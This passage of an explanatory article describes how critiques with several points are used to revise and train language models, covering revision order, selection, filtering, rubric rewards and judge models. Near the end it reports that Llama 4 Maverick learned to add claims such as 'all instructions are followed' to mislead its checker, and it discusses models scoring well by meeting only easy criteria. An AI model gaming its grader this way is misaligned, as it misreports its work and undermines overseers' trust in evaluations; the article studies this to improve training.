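Sequential revision makes more sense when one change alters what the other points refer to, as with the renamed variable. Similarly, comments on a report's structure should come before comments on its individual paragraphs. If the points are independent local corrections, sequential revision may also suit critiques so long that the model would omit many points, or small models whose performance drops quickly as points are added. Even then, small groups of points need fewer rounds than single points,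 which gives the model fewer chances to damage the text. No published experiment has compared groups of different sizes, so this advice is based on the arithmetic.

Suppose a library manager asks for four changes to a draft notice: correct the reopening date, address it to "members" instead of "readers", cut the text to under 40 words, and mention online renewals. The first two changes are independent of the others, but the last two conflict because mentioning renewals adds words to a notice that needs to be shorter.

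If the manager sends the points one at a time in that order, the text after the third revision might be:

> Dear members, the library closes on Monday 3 March for a new boiler and reopens on Tuesday 11 March. The returns box stays open, and we won't charge fines on books due while we're closed.

The notice now has 36 words, which is within the limit. The last request then adds "You can renew your loans online", which brings it to 42 words, over the limit. Asking for the cut last would keep the notice within the limit, but the model would have to choose what to delete and might remove the fines or the new sentence on renewals.

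It is safer to send the conflicting points together and say how to reconcile them: "Cut the notice to under 40 words, including a mention of online renewals. Drop the apology and the closing line to make room, and keep the part about fines." The model might return:

> Dear readers, the library closes on Monday 3 March for a new boiler and reopens on Monday 10 March. The returns box stays open, you can renew loans online, and we will charge no fines.

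A second request can then correct the date and the form of address. Both corrections replace words one for one, so the notice stays at 35 words. The conflicting pair comes first because it forces the model to rewrite the whole text, which could undo earlier small corrections. Making those corrections afterwards is unlikely to disturb the compromise.

This order takes two revisions instead of four. With a capable model, the manager can send all four points in one message, with the same sentence on what to drop and keep, and follow up only on whatever the new notice still gets wrong.

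## What happens when models are trained on partial corrections?

Developers also collect revisions as training data, and a partial correction can then affect every later answer from a model trained on it. The simplest way to use revisions is fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to write a target text in response to a given prompt. Fine-tuning treats the whole target as correct. If the library's revised notice became a target, the model would learn from its 47 words and missing promise about fines as much as from its correct date and formal tone.

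What the model learns also depends on whether the prompt includes the critique. Early studies left it out and used only the improved answer, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training methods that use written feedback. A model trained that way learns to write such notices from the start. If the model sees the critique, it learns how to revise, and the library example would teach it that fixing two of four points is enough. The survey also warns that keeping the critique may teach models to follow feedback that is wrong.

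### Learning from the best of several revisions

Scheurer and colleagues introduced imitation learning from language feedback in the 2022 paper that contained the word-removal test. They tried it on summaries of 100 Reddit posts. A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used 5,000 posts. One round of the method has four steps:

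1. A model writes a draft summary x₀ of a post c, and a person writes feedback f on it.
2. A model reads c, x₀ and f and writes several candidate revisions (20 in 2022, 5 in 2023).
3. A scoring function rates how well each candidate follows the feedback, and the highest-scoring one, x₁*, becomes the target.
4. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model writes x₁* when it sees only c.

The last step minimises

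loss = −Σ log π(x₁* | c)

where π(x₁* | c) is the probability that the model gives to the target after reading the post, and the sum runs over all posts. The draft and the feedback don't appear in the formula, so the training example contains no record of any point that the revision missed.

Only the third step could keep partial corrections out, and neither version of it counts points. In 2022, the researchers converted the feedback and the candidates into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and picked the candidate closest to the feedback. In 2023, a language model answered whether the new text incorporated the feedback, and the score was

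R = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

averaged over five wordings of the question. A revision that fixes three points of four may get a lower score than a complete one, but it still becomes the target if no other candidate scores higher.

One of the examples published in 2022 shows this. A woman had written about a man she was seeing. According to the feedback, the summary should have mentioned that they had been together for seven months, that he was not passionate and didn't want sex, and that she was frustrated but thought she was in love. The best of the 20 candidates mentioned that they were dating and that she was frustrated, but left out the seven months, his lack of interest in sex and her feelings for him.

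The 2023 experiment measured how much selection helps. Crowd workers checked whether summaries fixed the most important point of the feedback.

| Summary | Fixes the most important point |
|---|---|
| Revision without feedback | 30.8% |
| Revision with feedback, picked at random from five | 49.6% |
| Revision with feedback, highest score of five | 57.4% |
| Written from scratch by a human annotator | 74.0% |

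If the five candidates had succeeded or failed independently, and the scoring model had always identified a success, the selected revision would have fixed the point about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.504⁵). Selection improved on a random pick by only eight percentage points, so either the candidates tended to fail together or the scoring model could not identify the successful ones. Human evaluators also preferred the model's choice to a random candidate only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the longest candidate over a random one. Choosing by embeddings did no better than chance on the larger dataset, which the researchers attribute to the more varied feedback from many annotators.

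Training on these imperfect targets still improved the model. After fine-tuning on 5,000 selected revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 31.3 per cent of the time, compared with 27.3 per cent after fine-tuning on the unrevised drafts and 28.9 per cent after fine-tuning on human summaries. Evidently, a flawed target can be useful if it is better than what the model would otherwise write. The harm from the remaining flaws is unknown, because neither paper compares a model trained on these revisions with one trained only on revisions that fixed everything.

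### Asking for one flaw at a time

The comments in the 2022 study often contained several requests. In 2023, paid annotators had to address "the single most important shortcoming" of each summary. If they followed this instruction, each critique raised only one problem, so no revision could be a partial correction.

This avoids the problem only in a narrow sense. The figures above imply that about 43 per cent of the selected revisions didn't fix the main point. The instruction also leaves the draft's lesser flaws unmentioned. If a summary has four flaws and the annotator names one, a revision that follows the feedback exactly may still have three. Such a revision is a worse training target than a partial correction that fixes two of the four.

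Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also narrows each critique. A language model criticises an answer against one principle from a written list, rewrites the answer, and may repeat this with other principles. The revisions become fine-tuning targets. Using one principle at a time gives the model less to overlook, but a critique based on a broad principle, such as one against harmful content, can still identify several faults in the same answer. As with other sequential revision, a later rewrite may also undo an earlier fix.

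The preference for identifying a single main flaw continues in recent work. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes feedback on stories and is rewarded partly for identifying the primary writing issue. Such feedback may suit a human writer who can work on one thing at a time, but a developer who wants complete corrections as training data also needs feedback on the other issues.

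### Filtering the revisions

Another approach is to collect critiques with many points and discard revisions that don't do enough. Yun and colleagues did this to train ReFeed, the summary reviser whose results appeared in the previous section. They started with about 29,000 combinations of a document, a summary and feedback. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B-preview, revised each summary, with the best available summary of the same document as a reference. A revision entered the training data only if it passed three tests:

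- it contained no factual errors (a faithfulness score of 1);
- it scored at least 0.5 for completeness and at least 0.5 for conciseness;
- it scored higher than the original summary on all three qualities.

About 7,700 examples, or 27 per cent, remained. A separate check also removed malformed and overlong outputs, so this count doesn't show how many revisions failed on quality.

A summary with a perfect score for one quality can't improve on it, so the third test left only summaries that were faulty in all three ways. ReFeed therefore learned from the kind of draft that gets a critique with several points. The prompt kept the feedback, with the three kinds in random order, and this shuffling made the trained model less sensitive to the order of the feedback.

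However, the filter checks qualities such as completeness, not individual points. If the feedback lists five missing facts, a revision that adds three of them and raises completeness from 0.3 to 0.6 passes, although two facts are still missing. The filter ensures only that every kind of feedback was at least partly addressed and that no quality got worse.

A developer could filter more strictly by labeling each request in a critique, as Yen and colleagues did, and excluding any revision that leaves a request unmet. In their sample, this would have excluded more than half of the revisions, and the remaining ones would probably have come mostly from short or easy critiques.

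Discarding so much data is wasteful, and *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) offers an alternative for instructions that list constraints. When an answer meets only some of the constraints, the method deletes the unmet ones from the instruction. An answer that met two of four constraints then becomes a complete answer to an instruction with two. Nobody seems to have applied this to critiques, but it would be simple. Deleting the points about length and renewals from the critique of the library notice would leave only the points that the revision addressed.

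The revision would still lack the promise about fines, so someone would also have to check for regressions. And if models usually miss the same kinds of point, the rewritten critiques would seldom include those points, so the model would get little training on them.

### Training on longer lists

Models may also miss points because their training prompts rarely make many demands at once. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that prompts in existing datasets typically have three to five constraints and never more than ten. They built 30,000 examples with many more constraints.

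Their method derives constraints from existing answers. Programs extract facts about an answer, such as its number of paragraphs, and language models propose qualitative constraints, such as a polite tone. Other models add a compatible selection of these to the original prompt. Several models then answer the new prompt, and models vote on which answer becomes the target. The votes depend on accuracy and concision as well as on how well each answer meets the constraints, so a winning answer may still miss one.

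The table shows the percentage of answers that met every constraint in a test with four levels of difficulty. The first row for each model gives the result of fine-tuning on the dataset from which Guo and colleagues derived theirs. The last row adds reinforcement learning, in which a program or judge model scores the model's answers by the share of constraints met, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

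| Model and training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original dataset | 19.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RECAST | 18.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RECAST and reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original dataset | 19.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RECAST | 14.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RECAST and reinforcement learning | 16.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

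Training on longer lists raised the average at the three harder levels from about 3 to 6 per cent for Llama and from about 3 to 8 per cent for Qwen, but didn't help at the easiest level. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's average at those harder levels further, to about 9 per cent, and left Qwen's at 8. The steps between the published figures suggest about 200 prompts per level, so a difference of two or three points at one level could be chance. The overall averages of about 32 per cent that Guo and colleagues emphasise also include scores that cover only some of the constraints.

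Even the best of these models met every constraint on fewer than one in ten prompts at the hardest level, compared with 13.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The experiment tested answers written from scratch, so any benefit for revision is an inference.

### A reward for each point or only for all of them

Reinforcement learning needs a score rather than finished targets, and that score determines how much credit a partial correction gets. One option is to reward the share of points fixed, as in RECAST. Another is to give 1 if a revision fixes every point and 0 otherwise. The table shows both scores, and their average, for four possible revisions of the library notice.

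| Revision | Points fixed | Reward for each point | Reward only for all | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Date, tone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | Date, tone, renewals | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| C | Length, tone, renewals | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| D | All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A common form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a reward for each point, the four revisions average 0.75, so training would encourage D, discourage A, and leave B and C alone. With a reward only for all points, the average is 0.25, so training would encourage D much more strongly and discourage the partial corrections A, B and C equally.

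If the model never writes D, the reward for each point still separates B and C from A, so the model moves from fixing two points towards fixing three, but the reward for all points gives every revision a zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Replay Failures as Successes* calls this a sparse reward.

A reward given only for meeting every criterion becomes rarer as the list of criteria grows. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. A model that independently met each criterion 90 per cent of the time would meet all 20 criteria in 12 per cent of its answers and all 40 in 1.5 per cent. The training therefore rewarded the model for the fraction of criteria it met.

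The drawback is that a model can get most of the reward by meeting the easy criteria and ignoring the hard one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a failure of this kind to the fixed weight that such rewards give each criterion, however hard it is to meet. In the notice example, a model that always fixed the date, the tone and the renewals but never the length would score 0.75 every time.

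He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the options directly in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Llama 4 Maverick on prompts with machine-written rubrics, and a separate model checked each answer against its rubric. They then tested the model on 1,645 expert-written dialogues that averaged 6 to 10 criteria each, depending on the category. The figures are the percentages of answers that met every criterion.

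| Training reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Only for all criteria | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| For each criterion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The reward for meeting the whole rubric raised the average by 6.7 percentage points, three times the gain from rewarding each criterion separately. He and colleagues suggest that the whole-rubric reward pushes the model to meet all the criteria instead of only some. The test also counted only answers that met every criterion, so this reward trained the model on what the test measured.

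Some caution about the table is warranted, because the last average doesn't match the figures in its row, which average 52.8. That would put the mixed reward below the reward for each criterion instead of above it. The third row is also odd, because the reward for each criterion gave the best result on instructions from earlier turns but left the model worse at complex instructions than before training. If someone swapped those two figures by mistake, the row would look like the others. He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

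Some designs fall between the two rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a rule that gives no content reward if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise the answer gets a weighted sum over all criteria. If the manager called the date and the length essential, revisions A, B and C would all get nothing. The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts criteria into groups and gives a group's weight only when the answer meets all of its criteria. If the date and the renewals were in one group and the length and tone in the other, B would get half the reward. A would get almost nothing, because it fixes one point from each group.

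These experiments all rewarded answers to instructions. The closest recent work on revision is *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), in which a model writes an answer, receives written feedback and writes a second answer. The reward scores the second answer as a whole, without tracking which parts of the feedback the model used. No published study seems to have trained a reviser with reinforcement learning on critiques with several points and compared the two kinds of reward.

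Such a study would also have to reward the model for keeping to the four requirements that the draft already met, which the critique doesn't mention. Otherwise, a revision that met the word limit by deleting the promise about fines would fix all four points in the critique and earn the full reward under either scheme.

### Judges that prefer the uncorrected answer

Selection, filtering and rewards usually depend on a judge model, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges often fail to recognise a correction. They took the cases in which a revision written with feedback had fixed the flaw and one written without feedback had not, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the better revision or declare a tie.

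| Model that wrote the revisions | Drafts | Cases | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted flaws | 205 | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted flaws | 574 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real conversations | 215 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real conversations | 274 | 54% |

Some of the remaining cases are ties rather than preferences for the flawed answer. The results for real conversations also depend on the unreliable labels described earlier. Still, with planted flaws and the stronger reviser, the judge did not prefer the only corrected answer almost half the time.

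The researchers link these errors to the judge's tendency to favour changes to tone and formatting. Revisions written without feedback contained more of these changes, while those written with feedback contained more changes to facts, completeness and logic.

A developer who used such a judge to choose between revisions would therefore put many uncorrected answers into the training data. Preference training would make this worse, because it moves a model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, so it would sometimes train the model to avoid the correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training but didn't test this. The judge might do even worse when a critique raises several points, since it would have to notice that one revision fixes three points and the other fixes only two.

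The judge in this test was given the user's request and the two answers, but not the feedback. Giving it the critique and asking about each point separately should help, although the judge in Harada and colleagues' experiment checked explicit constraints and still passed far too many answers. Training also rewards a model for exploiting such leniency. In early runs, He and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick had begun adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the model that checked them. They added criteria against self-praise and unfinished answers, and trained the checker on human judgements. Its F1 score for agreement with people, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.515 to 0.728.

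Using the same model to write and judge revisions adds a further bias. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one was correct. Gemini chose the correct one 87.7 per cent of the time when it could fix the flaw without feedback, and 72.2 per cent of the time when it needed feedback to do so. Qwen3-8B recognised its own corrected answers 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the stronger judge. A model that selects its own training data is therefore most likely to overlook an uncorrected flaw when it needed the critique to fix it.
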